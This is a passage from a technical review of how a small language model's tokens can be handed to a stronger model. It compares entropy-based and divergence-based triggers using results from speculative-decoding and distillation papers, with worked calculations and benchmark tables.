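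The method may also suit high-entropy tokens because its small adjustments to the probabilities can change the favourite token only when the choice is already close. The paper found that most of the tokens the method changed were close choices. This reason doesn't apply to takeovers, since a strong model can overrule the small one at any token. The results therefore support correcting some uncertain tokens, but they don't show that uncertain tokens are the best ones to hand to a strong model.

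### Missing knowledge and free choice

Entropy is high when the small model doesn't know how to continue, but also when it has several good ways to continue. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) illustrates this with two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a spread-out distribution means the model lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" has many, so even a perfect model would spread its probability. The first kind of uncertainty is called epistemic and the second aleatoric, and a takeover can help only with epistemic uncertainty.

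Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model to tell whether a small model's uncertainty came from missing knowledge or free choice. They ran a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Wikipedia articles too new to be in its training data, and collected tokens where its entropy was between 2 and 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats). If a LLaMA model with 30 or 65 billion parameters had near-zero entropy at the same token, they labelled the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. If the larger model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they labelled the small model's uncertainty as free choice.

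They then trained a probe, here a linear classifier, to predict the label from the small model's internal activations. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 with the 30-billion-parameter model's labels and 0.93 with the 65-billion-parameter model's. The best threshold on the small model's entropy reached 0.54, barely better than guessing.

The comparison understates how useful entropy is, because all the tokens had nearly the same entropy. The researchers chose narrow bands because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated over the full range, so entropy does help predict whether the larger model will be certain. But among tokens with an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, the exact value is almost no help in identifying the kind of uncertainty, while the activations help a lot.

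The task was also easier than deciding when to trigger in practice, because the test data had equal numbers of both labels and left out tokens where the larger model's entropy fell between the two classes. When the researchers included those tokens and split the classes at 1 bit, accuracy with labels from the 65-billion-parameter model fell from about 85 percent to about 75 percent. Probes trained on Wikipedia also did somewhat worse on other kinds of text. With labels from the 30-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.88 on a question-and-answer site, 0.82 on code and 0.79 on multilingual parliamentary proceedings.

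A version without training used the small model's tendency to copy. The researchers gave the model the text, one of its own candidate next tokens, and the text again, then measured how far its entropy fell. They expected it to copy the token if it lacked knowledge, but not if several tokens could reasonably come next. The method achieved AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter model, but it failed on another model family, Pythia, and it requires a separate pass over the doubled text for each candidate token.

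When neither model has learned the answer, the method wrongly labels their uncertainty as free choice. This error matters less for a trigger than for a theory of uncertainty, because a strong model that is just as uncertain is unlikely to provide a useful correction. Not triggering may then be the right decision.

Later papers look for ways to separate the two kinds of uncertainty that take less computation or apply more generally. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) covers these probes and others that estimate from a single pass how much several sampled answers would disagree. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) studies models that send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and treats disagreement among the experts as a sign of missing knowledge. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) computes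 a separate score for each kind of uncertainty. It estimates uncertainty at each token by randomly mixing the activations of the model's upper layers, which requires only one response.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can't learn to recognise uncertainty from questions that are easy for the model or that it has memorised. A probe trained on familiar benchmarks may therefore fail on hard problems.

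It is also unclear how much a better separation would improve error detection. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) estimated missing knowledge from how strongly a token's probability responds to small changes in the model's parameters. This estimate alone was slightly worse than plain entropy at predicting whether an answer was right. One reason may be that wrong final answers looked better supported by the training data than right ones.

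### The same model on different benchmarks

Althoubi tested whether low entropy in the tokens of a final answer predicts that the answer is right, using eight sampled answers to each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is larger than most small models in the correction loop. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, the AUROC was 0.803 on AIME but only 0.389 on MATH-500. A value below 0.5 means the relationship is reversed, so on MATH-500 this model's right answers tended to have higher entropy than its wrong ones. Both benchmarks require a number rather than a choice among options, so the answer format does not explain the difference.

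Reversing the signal would not fix the problem, because it would then fail on AIME. The direction also differed between model families. On MATH-500, all four Qwen3 configurations scored between 0.59 and 0.62, while every Gemma-3 and Olmo-3 model scored below 0.5.

Part of the reason may be where entropy is measured. By the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, the preceding text has usually determined what that answer will be. Entropy at that point may reflect how strongly the text determined the answer rather than whether the answer is right. A trigger would act earlier, during the reasoning, where entropy could be more informative.

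Grünefeld and colleagues recorded entropy over the full vocabulary, along with two other measures of uncertainty, at every token of answers by five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They summarised each answer by its average uncertainty in the early, middle and late parts and by how steeply and steadily the uncertainty fell, then trained a classifier to predict whether the final answer was right. On the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81 for all five models. On the logic puzzles of ProntoQA, it was 0.80 for the largest model but between 0.52 and 0.67 for the other four. Entropy during the reasoning seems useful in small models, but again not equally on every task.

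Predicting that an answer will be wrong is also easier than finding the token to replace. In two answers examined closely, uncertainty peaked highest at structural boundaries, such as the opening and the "Final Answer" heading. The peak where the incorrect answer went wrong was smaller. A trigger with a single threshold would have fired on the headings first.

Agreement among sampled answers was much steadier in Althoubi's tests. This score also uses the entropy formula, but each distinct answer's probability is its share of the eight samples. Averaged over the five benchmarks, its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model, and it never fell below 0.59 on any benchmark. But the score requires eight complete answers and doesn't identify which token went wrong, so it suits a system that hands over whole questions. It also fails when all the samples give the same wrong answer.

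### Near-zero entropy in very small models

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) makes the stronger claim that token entropy is "blind" in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The study tested seven pairs of models, each with a small model of 360 million to 1 billion parameters and a larger one, on five benchmarks. Each of the 35 combinations of pair and benchmark used 20 to 50 questions. The small models wrote up to 128 tokens at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. Mudgal computed entropy from the 20 highest logits and averaged it over each answer. By Mudgal's count, the average was below 0.01 bits in 32 of the 35 combinations, and it looked the same for right and wrong answers.

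Counting 35 combinations overstates the evidence, because this entropy depends only on the small model. The seven pairs contain four different small models, so there are only 20 distinct settings.

An example in the paper casts doubt on its measurements. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a logged entropy of 0.000 bits. When Mudgal sampled five answers to the same question, the model gave D, A, B, D and C. Mudgal interprets this as the model being sure of its token but unsure of its answer. But if the answer is a single letter, the token is the answer, and with entropy that low, nearly every sample should have been D.

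According to Mudgal, tokens in such answers have probabilities above 0.999. If D had a probability of 0.999, each sample would have a 0.001 chance of being something else. Three of the five samples were something else, and there are 10 ways to choose which three, so the chance of this happening is about

10 × 0.001³ = 0.00000001

or 1 in 100 million. Even this is generous, because a probability of 0.999 would give an entropy of about 0.011 bits. A reading of 0.000 bits requires D to have a probability of at least 0.99997, which makes the chance about 1 in 4 trillion.

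Averaging over a longer answer does not explain the discrepancy either. Even if the logged value was a mean over the maximum of 128 tokens, with all the uncertainty at one of them, the chance of three different answers out of five would be below 1 in 200,000.

The logged entropy therefore cannot describe the distribution that the five samples came from. The cause is unknown. The software may have chosen the first answer by greedy decoding and logged the entropy after that step, when it is always 0. It may have read the entropy at the wrong position, such as the marker that ends the answer, which is almost certain to follow a single letter. Or the two runs may have used different prompts.

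Other results in the paper suggest problems with the software. Each WinoGrande question has two options, so guessing should give 50 percent, but Qwen2.5-0.5B scored between 5 and 8 percent and Llama-3.2-1B scored 0. The program probably failed to recognise many of their answers. The paper also gives the typical answer length as 2 to 5 tokens in one place and 30 to 120 in another.

Grünefeld and colleagues tested models of the same families and sizes as these two, and their classifier reached AUROCs of 0.81 for the Qwen model and 0.76 for the Llama model on GSM8K. Small size alone therefore doesn't make token-level uncertainty useless. But those answers contained worked reasoning. Entropy may still provide little information about short multiple-choice answers, and Mudgal's measurements aren't enough to determine whether it does.

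Mudgal recommends using disagreement among five sampled answers to decide which questions go to the larger model. With SmolLM2-360M as the small model and Phi-3.5-mini as the larger one, this raised accuracy by 26 points on average. But the comparison of seven methods didn't include one that sent the same share of questions at random. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the system sent 80 percent of questions to the larger model. Sending that many to a much better model would probably raise accuracy even if they were chosen at random.

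A test that takes little compute would catch a faulty entropy log. It draws the next token several hundred times from the same text, with the same settings, and compares how often each token appears with its logged probability. A token logged at 0.999 should appear nearly every time. Saving the raw logits with their position in the text, the temperature and any filters also lets researchers recalculate the entropy if the numbers look wrong.

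## Triggering on divergence from a stronger model

A divergence trigger can catch confident errors that an entropy trigger misses, but it also fires on harmless differences between the two models. How often these false alarms occur depends on the measure of divergence and on how reliable the strong model is.

### What the comparison needs

The trigger needs both models' next-token distributions for the same text, so the strong model has to process even the tokens it doesn't generate. Any temperature or filter should apply to both distributions or to neither.

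The models must also divide text into the same tokens. Suppose both are about to write 128, but the small model writes it digit by digit while the strong model has one token for the whole number. The small model gives 0.95 to "1" and 0.05 to "2", and the strong model gives 0.95 to "128" and 0.05 to "2". Matching tokens by their text gives a total variation of 0.95, although the models agree. Comparing only the first character gives 0, but it would also give 0 if the small model were about to write 137. Comparing the probabilities each model gives to the whole number or word is safer, but it takes extra passes and delays the takeover. The experiments below avoid the problem by pairing models that share a vocabulary.

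Some commercial interfaces return log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, and others return none. A short list is enough to estimate some measures, such as total variation, if all unlisted tokens are treated as a single token called "other". This estimate is never too high, and it is too low by at most the smaller of the two models' probabilities for "other". If the list contains the strong model's top 20 tokens and their probabilities add up to 0.99, the error is at most 0.01.

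KL(small‖strong) has no such limit. If the small model gives 0.90 probability to one token outside the list and divides the rest among the listed tokens in the strong model's proportions, total variation is between 0.89 and 0.90. KL(small‖strong) is at least 3.8 nats but could be far higher, depending on how much of its last 0.01 the strong model gives to that token. The trigger would fire either way, but a few such positions could dominate an average of KL(small‖strong).

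Felicio found that total variation computed from 64 listed tokens and a remainder was too low by a median of 0.1 percent, and by 7 percent at the 95th percentile. An interface that returns only text can show that the strong model produced a different token, but not the probability it assigned to that token.

### How the measures behave

The two directions of KL can rank the same positions in opposite orders. The table shows three positions, each with two possible tokens. Divergences are in nats, except for total variation.

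| Position | Small model | Strong model | KL(small‖strong) | KL(strong‖small) | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the small model is unsure | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.999, 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 3.45 |
| Only the strong model is unsure | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.76 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Both are unsure | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

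When only the small model is uncertain, it splits its probability evenly between two tokens, one of which has almost no probability under the strong model. Half of the small model's samples are that token, so KL(small‖strong) is high. When only the strong model is uncertain, it gives two tokens equal probability, but the small model nearly always writes the same one. KL(strong‖small) is then high because the small model gives the other token almost no probability.

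For takeovers, KL(small‖strong) gives the more useful order in this example because it averages over the tokens the small model might write. KL(strong‖small), which Ye and colleagues use, is more likely to trigger a takeover when the small model puts most of its probability on one of several good options. The choice matters less when the models confidently disagree, because both divergences are then high.

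Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation give the first two positions the same score, because swapping the models leaves both measures unchanged. Cross-entropy gives those positions different scores, but it scores the second and third the same, even though the models agree completely at the third.

KL also depends on how the software handles zero probabilities. Suppose both models give three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and a top-p filter of 0.95 is applied only to the strong model. The filter removes the third token, so KL(small‖strong) becomes infinite, while total variation is only 0.02 and Jensen-Shannon divergence 0.007. Replacing the zero with a tiny probability makes KL finite, but its value then depends on the replacement: 0.18 nats with one in a million and 0.45 nats with one in a trillion.

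### Fuzzy speculative decoding

Speculative decoding also has to decide when to keep a small model's token, so it offers evidence on which measure to use. *Fuzzy Speculative Decoding for a Tunable Accuracy-Runtime Tradeoff* (Holsman, Huang and Dhingra, 2025) replaces the usual acceptance rule with a divergence threshold. The small model drafts several tokens, and the strong model computes its distribution at each position in one pass. The method keeps the drafted tokens as long as the divergence between the two models' distributions is below the threshold. At the first position above it, the strong model writes the token and the small model starts drafting again. Apart from drafting in batches, this is the correction loop with a divergence trigger.

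In a preliminary test on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, as the threshold rose, Jensen-Shannon divergence kept accuracy higher than KL(strong‖small), total variation or versions of all three that used only the top tokens did. This is only modest evidence for Jensen-Shannon divergence, because the paper plots the results as curves without a table of scores and does not test KL(small‖strong).

The main experiments all used Jensen-Shannon divergence. The table gives accuracy in percent, with tokens per second in brackets. HumanEval is a set of programming tasks.

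| Models | Benchmark | Small alone | Strong alone | Standard speculative | Fuzzy, low threshold | Fuzzy, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | GSM8K | 84.6 | 94.9 | 95.1 (16.8) | 95.2 (19.5) | 93.1 (22.0) |
| | CommonsenseQA | 73.8 | 83.6 | 84.1 (13.5) | 84.0 (14.4) | 82.1 (19.5) |
| | MMLU | 72.2 | 86.2 | 84.8 (15.8) | 84.0 (17.0) | 82.6 (18.8) |
| | HumanEval | 63.2 | 79.1 | 77.4 (20.5) | 78.9 (22.3) | 77.4 (23.6) |
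| Gemma 2, 2B and 27B | GSM8K | 57.5 | 90.7 | 90.8 (16.2) | 89.6 (18.4) | 86.1 (21.5) |
| | CommonsenseQA | 64.6 | 83.0 | 83.1 (11.5) | 82.3 (13.9) | 79.5 (17.5) |
| | MMLU | 55.2 | 75.3 | 76.8 (12.2) | 75.6 (13.3) | 74.2 (16.1) |
| | HumanEval | 40.9 | 75.6 | 76.2 (12.4) | 78.7 (13.6) | 75.8 (14.3) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | GSM8K | 89.9 | 94.9 | 95.1 (17.4) | 94.7 (21.4) | 94.0 (22.0) |
| | CommonsenseQA | 80.2 | 86.9 | 86.8 (14.0) | 86.6 (16.1) | 85.9 (20.9) |
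| | MMLU | 71.9 | 82.7 | 82.2 (16.0) | 82.0 (18.0) | 81.7 (20.7) |
| | HumanEval | 68.1 | 80.9 | 82.1 (15.2) | 81.9 (17.1) | 78.3 (17.7) |

With the low threshold, generation was faster on every benchmark, and accuracy was never more than 1.2 points below standard speculative decoding, so many of the drafts that the standard rule rejects must be harmless. The high threshold lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points. Accuracy also depended on which drafts the rule accepted. When Holsman and colleagues accepted drafts at random on CommonsenseQA with the Gemma pair, accuracy was much lower, even in runs where the strong model wrote more of the text.

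The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms, so the unit of its thresholds is unclear. It suggests a threshold of 0.7 for the Gemma pair. Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, so software that uses nats would accept every draft at that threshold, and GSM8K accuracy would be the small model's 57.5 percent. The reported accuracy was 89.6 percent, so the threshold is probably in bits, equivalent to 0.49 nats.

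Holsman and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a whole answer can drift from the strong model's distribution. The limit is the number of tokens multiplied by the share that the small model wrote and by the threshold. For a 300-token answer with a share of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.4 bits, the limit is 108 bits. Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit, so this limit guarantees nothing, and the evidence for the method is its benchmark scores.

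### Predicting how often the models disagree

Under greedy decoding, a takeover changes the text only where the two models have different top tokens. Felicio tested how well average divergence predicts the share of such positions, using GSM8K problems and 43 pairs of a strong model and a draft model. The draft was a compressed copy of the strong model in 23 pairs and a smaller model from the same family in the other 20. Felicio used total variation directly as the prediction, but took the square root of KL(strong‖small) and multiplied it by a conversion factor measured beforehand. The table gives mean relative errors.

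| Predictor | Compressed copies | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| KL, conversion factor from the task itself | 9.3% | 12.5% |
| KL, conversion factor from the strong model's full reference corpus | 16.6% | 43.5% |

As with compressed copies, total variation therefore closely matches disagreement for the kind of model pair that the correction loop uses, at least on grade-school mathematics.

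KL does worse mainly because it is averaged over tokens. Suppose there are two 100-token texts, one with a KL of 0.01 nats at every token and the other with 1 nat at a single token and 0 at the rest. Both average 0.01 nats. But disagreement at each token roughly follows the square root of KL, which averages 0.1 in the first text and 0.01 in the second. The same average KL can therefore correspond to very different numbers of disagreements. On GSM8K, most of the divergence is at a few tokens, whereas on ordinary prose it is spread more evenly, so a factor for converting KL to disagreement on one doesn't work on the other.

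This is a strong reason to report average total variation when comparing models across texts, but a weaker reason to use total variation as the trigger, because a trigger scores each token separately. Apart from the averaging problem, the two measures were closely related. Mean total variation was between 0.44 and 0.51 times the mean square root of KL in all 42 combinations of model and text. The relationship weakens when divergence is large, because KL keeps rising while total variation levels off.

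The number of disagreements also does not show how much harm they do. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B (setting some of its weights to zero). Both produced the same divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same rate of disagreement, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Why a KL guarantee stops at log 2

Sharma (2026) proves in *When Is a Draft Accepted?* that if a trigger must catch every case where the two models have different top tokens, its threshold on KL(strong‖small) can be no higher than log 2, or 0.69 nats.

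Let a and b be the strong model's highest and second-highest probabilities. For the small model to choose a different token, some other token must at least draw level with the strong model's favourite. The distribution that achieves this with the least KL gives the top two tokens (a + b)/2 each and leaves the others unchanged. Its KL(strong‖small) is

a log [2a / (a + b)] + b log [2b / (a + b)]

The first term is at most log 2, because a is at most 1 and the fraction inside the logarithm is at most 2. The second term is never positive, because b is no larger than a. The sum therefore can't exceed log 2, however confident the strong model is.

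| Strong model's top two probabilities | Lowest KL(strong‖small) at which the top tokens can differ |
|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Approaching 1 and 0 | Approaching 0.69 |

The ceiling occurs when the small model splits its probability evenly between the right token and one that the strong model rules out. A threshold of 1 nat on KL(strong‖small) would not trigger a correction there, although under sampling the small model would write the wrong token half the time. KL(small‖strong) grows without limit in the same situation. If there are only two possible tokens and the strong model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the two models' top tokens can differ only once KL(small‖strong) reaches 1.61 nats.

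Sharma shows that the log 2 ceiling also applies to looser rules, which accept any token with a high enough probability under the strong model. One such rule accepts a token if that probability is within a margin t of the highest. Under this rule, a KL(strong‖small) below about t²/2 (0.045 nats for a margin of 0.3) guarantees acceptance.

Total variation has a similar limit. Felicio proves that the two models' top tokens can differ only if total variation is at least half the gap between the strong model's top two probabilities. That gap is at most 1, so no threshold above 0.5 can guarantee that the top tokens agree.

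These are worst cases, and a higher threshold may still work well on average. The guarantee is unnecessary in a system that runs both models and decodes greedily, because the system can compare their top tokens directly. Divergence is then useful for ranking the positions where those tokens differ.

### Where loose acceptance rules fail

A verification rule is lossy if it gives up an exact match with the strong model's distribution for speed. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) points out that the fuzzy rule's decision at each position doesn't depend on which token the small model drew. Suppose the small model gives 0.95 to a good token and 0.05 to a bad one, while the strong model gives them 0.9999 and 0.0001. The total variation distance is 0.05 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.02 nats, low enough that most thresholds would accept either token. Standard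 speculative decoding would reject the bad token 99.8 percent of the time when it was drawn.

Holsman and colleagues avoided this risk because their small models drafted greedily and would always have written the good token. A trigger for a small model that samples could also test how surprising the drawn token is, much like the rollback rule in *Big Little Decoder*.

Rules that accept every token with at least a set fraction of the strong model's highest token probability can also fail, because the small model's probabilities determine how often each accepted token appears. If the strong model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the small model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and the rule accepts both, the second token appears 90 percent of the time instead of the strong model's 30 percent.

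Such a rule lost more accuracy on harder problems. It scored 0.38 points lower on GSM8K and 6.67 points lower on AIME than a strong model limited to the same allowed tokens. The AIME gap is two problems on a 30-problem test, so its exact size is uncertain. But a related rule from Medusa, a system that drafts several tokens at once, also lost accuracy on the competition problems of MATH, scoring 69.8 percent against 76.1 percent for its matching baseline. A threshold that causes little loss on easy problems may therefore be too loose for hard ones.

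The most useful result for choosing a measure comes from the review's comparison of two loosened rules for handling tokens that the small model overrates. The test used Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 0.5 billion parameters on short Python tasks. One rule blended the two models' probabilities for overrated tokens, and 50 to 66 percent of the programs passed, compared with 75.7 percent under standard speculative decoding. The other capped every token's probability at a set multiple of the strong model's, and the pass rate stayed between 75 and 76 percent.

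This suggests that most of the damage comes from tokens to which the small model gives far more probability than the strong one, the tokens that KL(small‖strong) weights most heavily. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the capped rule accepted about 5.6 tokens per pass of the strong model, barely more than the standard 5.4, while blending accepted between 6 and 9. Some of the difference in quality may come from how much of the small model's text each rule let through.

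### Style and synonyms

Some false alarms come from harmless differences in wording, and merging synonyms before computing the divergence would remove them. Counting the two synonyms in row (e) of the earlier five-row table as one token gives that token a probability of 0.98 under both models and reduces every divergence to 0. However, it is hard to know which tokens are interchangeable in a given sentence. "Plus" and "and" mean the same in "two plus two", but not in most other places.

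AutoJudge, one of the methods in the review, trains a judge that tries to learn which differences are harmless from swaps that did or didn't change the final answer. Its reliability depended heavily on the training mix. With nine parts mathematics to one part code, average accuracy on MATH was 83.1 percent, and with the proportions reversed it was 64.5 percent. The code-heavy judge also did worse on the Python tasks, with 57.9 percent against 76.7, partly because it accepted more of the small model's tokens. A filter for harmless differences can therefore add errors on unfamiliar text.

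*Efficient Thought Space Exploration Through Strategic Intervention* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the models over a tree of possible continuations instead of only the next token, and lets the strong model guide the small one where they diverge. The method matched systems that sample many answers and generated a fifth as many tokens. In principle, this comparison should give less weight to differences in phrasing that lead to the same next step, but the main result doesn't isolate that effect.

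### When the strong model is unsure

Divergence can also be high because the strong model spreads its probability over several good continuations while the small model puts most of its probability on one. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) measured how often this uncertainty occurs in answers to AIME problems. The strong model, Qwen3-8B, had an entropy of at least 1.0 at 18.5 percent of its tokens, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it did at only 6.8 percent of its own tokens.

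If the two rates were the same on shared text, the strong model would be unsure and the small one more confident at more than one token in ten. That is over twice the 4.9 percent of tokens that Fu and colleagues found to need correction, though they used different models and texts. Small models trained to minimise KL(small‖strong) may be especially prone to false alarms under KL(strong‖small), because their training barely penalises dropping one of several good options.

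Jin and colleagues showed in a toy experiment that a teacher's guidance can be unreliable when the teacher is unsure. They trained a student distribution over 80 options, using the difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities for one sampled option at a time. The student's top choice changed 7.3 times on average with a confident teacher and 84.0 times with an unsure one. To address this, they added KL(strong‖small) to the training objective only where the teacher's entropy exceeded 0.8, so that the student would keep several options open. This raised Pass@8, the share of problems solved by at least one of eight answers, by 1.4 to 5.1 points over standard on-policy distillation.

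That evidence is about training. In live text, the strong model writes only one token at a takeover, which can't convey its range of options, and replacing one good token with another gains nothing. But blocking every takeover where the strong model's entropy is high would also block useful ones. A takeover is still worthwhile if the strong model gives a probability of 0.2 to each of five good tokens and almost none to the small model's token.

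A better filter divides the strong model's probability for the small model's token by the strong model's highest token probability, and allows a takeover only when this ratio is low. If the strong model is split evenly between two tokens and the small model picks either one, the ratio is 1 and there is no takeover. In the five-token example, the ratio is close to 0, so the filter allows a takeover. However, the fraction-based acceptance rule uses the same test and lost accuracy on hard problems, so the cutoff would need checking on problems of the intended difficulty.

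### When the strong model is wrong

No divergence measure shows which model is right. In row (d) of the five-row table, the small model makes a confident error by preferring token 1. If token 1 were correct, every score would stay the same, but a takeover would lower the chance of success by 0.96 instead of raising it by that amount.

The results for fuzzy speculative decoding are weak evidence that this happens. On HumanEval, the Gemma pair with the low threshold scored 78.7 percent, compared with 75.6 for the strong model alone, so some of the small model's tokens may have been better than the strong model's. But the difference is only about five of 164 problems. Standard speculative decoding, which should match the strong model apart from chance, also differed from it by up to 1.7 points elsewhere in the same table.

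R2R's labels can't show how common the problem is, because they treat the strong model's answer as the standard. Measuring it requires rollouts from each model's token at positions where the trigger fires, on questions with known answers.

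## Confident errors, and other places where the two signals disagree

Entropy and divergence can each be high or low at a token, which gives four cases. *TIP* (Xu et al.) uses these cases to study which tokens a teacher should correct in on-policy distillation, with divergence measured as KL(small‖strong). The last column of the table shows where the rows of the earlier five-row table belong.

| Case | Entropy | Divergence | Share of tokens | Rows |
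|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure and contradicted | High | High | 40–52% together with the next case | (c) |
| Unsure but in agreement | High | Low | (counted above) | (a) |
| Confident but contradicted | Low | High | 3–15% | (d), (e) |
| Confident and in agreement | Low | Low | 40–47% | (b) |

The two triggers behave differently only in the middle two cases. In the confident but contradicted case, an entropy trigger misses the synonyms in row (e) as well as the error in row (d), so not every token it misses is an error.

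About half of all tokens count as "unsure" here, so the label doesn't imply high uncertainty. A trigger with a threshold of 1 nat would probably not fire on most of them, since Jin and colleagues' small model reached an entropy of 1.0 at only 6.8 percent of its tokens.

### Why entropy can't find confident errors

If a score f never falls as entropy rises, every token with entropy above h scores at least f(h). A trigger that picks the highest scores must therefore select all of those tokens before it reaches a confident error with entropy h, unless some scores tie and it chooses among them at random. If 40 percent of tokens are in the two unsure cases, the trigger has to hand over 40 percent of the text before it reaches the first confident error. Even then, the error scores the same as a correct token with the same entropy.

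In their version of the proof, Xu and colleagues also assume that f(0) = 0, so confident tokens score close to zero whether they are right or wrong. A system that samples tokens in proportion to their entropy, instead of taking those with the highest entropy, has a small chance of selecting confident errors.

Their remedy is a score that is high when either signal is high:

s = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − d)

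Here h and d are the entropy and the divergence, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within a batch of training text. A token where the small model is confident but the stronger model disagrees, with h = 0.05 and d = 0.80, scores 1 − 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.81. A token where h and d are both 0.05 scores only 0.10.

The formula treats the two signals alike, so a token with h = 0.80 and d = 0.05 also scores 0.81. The small model is unsure about this token, but the strong model agrees with it, so a takeover would achieve almost nothing. The rescaling is also sensitive to extreme values. If divergences in a batch range from 0 to 20 nats, a token with a divergence of 2 nats gets a d of only 0.10.

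### What the contradicted tokens look like

Xu and colleagues give five examples from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter teacher. In one, the small model spreads its probability for the next token in a formula across tokens such as "text", "Delta" and "frac", while the teacher assigns 92 percent to "cot", the function the problem is about. The small model's entropy is 1.38 nats, so an entropy trigger with a threshold of 1 nat would fire.

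Three other examples are confident but contradicted, and a takeover looks less useful in each of them:

- The small model writes "roots of the form k cos(4π/7)" and gives "k" a probability of 99.8 percent. The strong model prefers "2", at 49.9 percent, but still gives "k" 30.3 percent. The phrase repeats the problem correctly, so this is probably a harmless difference.
- The small model adds 16 + 72 + 72 + 36 + 4 and writes 190, with 91.2 percent on the final 0. The strong model prefers a 6. The correct sum is 200, so the mistake came at the first digit, and a takeover at the last one would produce 196. The small model needed only to show that the sum wasn't zero, so neither mistake matters to that step.
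- The small model writes cot B as sin B / cos B, which is upside down. The strong model objects to the first "B", but "sin" is already in place by then.

Divergence can therefore peak after the mistake, once the text has become awkward to continue. The "k" example also depends on the direction of KL. KL(strong‖small) is 5.27 nats, but KL(small‖strong) is about 1.2, because the strong model gives the small model's choice a fairly high probability.

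Xu and colleagues multiply KL(strong‖small) by 1 − h to find tokens where the small model is confident but the strong model disagrees. They use this direction because KL(small‖strong) barely reflects which alternatives a confident small model gives too little probability. That makes sense for training, where the aim may be to teach the small model those alternatives, but less sense for a trigger.

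### The training experiments

The main experiments used mathematics problems and three pairs of models. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 answers per problem, after training on all tokens or on a selected share of them.

| Strong → small | Test | All tokens | Entropy 50% | Entropy 20% | Entropy 10% | Confident but contradicted 20% | Confident but contradicted 10% | Combined 50% | Combined 20% |
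|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B → 4B | MATH-500 | 76.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 70.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 79.1 | 77.6 |
| | AIME 2024 | 21.9 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 25.7 | 24.5 |
| | AIME 2025 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 21.5 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 17.1 | 21.9 | 23.2 |
| Llama, 70B → 8B | MATH-500 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 73.6 | 72.5 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 74.2 |
| | AIME 2024 | 21.5 | 25.3 | 18.8 | 20.6 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
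| | AIME 2025 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 11.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B → 1.5B | MATH-500 | 55.1 | 54.9 | 54.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 55.8 |
| | AIME 2024 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Training on only the confident but contradicted tokens came close to training on all tokens in most rows, so these tokens carry a useful signal that entropy doesn't capture. At equal budgets, though, training on high-entropy tokens did better in ten of the 18 comparisons, including most of those with the Llama pair.

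The combined score beat entropy in all 18 comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.0 points. Some of the gain may come from a difference in how Xu and colleagues selected tokens. They sampled at random in proportion to entropy, but always took the highest-scoring tokens when using the combined score. Ranking by the combined score does matter, though, since the Qwen3 model reached 79.1 percent on MATH-500 when trained on the half of tokens with the highest scores, and 72.3 percent with the lowest half.

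Divergence alone did worse at small budgets. For the Qwen3 pair, training on the 10 percent of tokens with the highest KL(small‖strong) gave 74.3, 19.2 and 15.3 percent on the three tests, 1.8 to 2.3 points below training on the confident but contradicted tokens. At 50 percent, divergence gave 76.3, 21.5 and 21.1 percent, about the same as training on all tokens. *Less is More: Early Stopping Rollout for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The 100 tokens with the highest KL in each answer accounted for about 93 percent of the training loss, but training on them raised accuracy by only about 3 points from 51 percent. Training on 100 tokens chosen by entropy matched training on the full answers.

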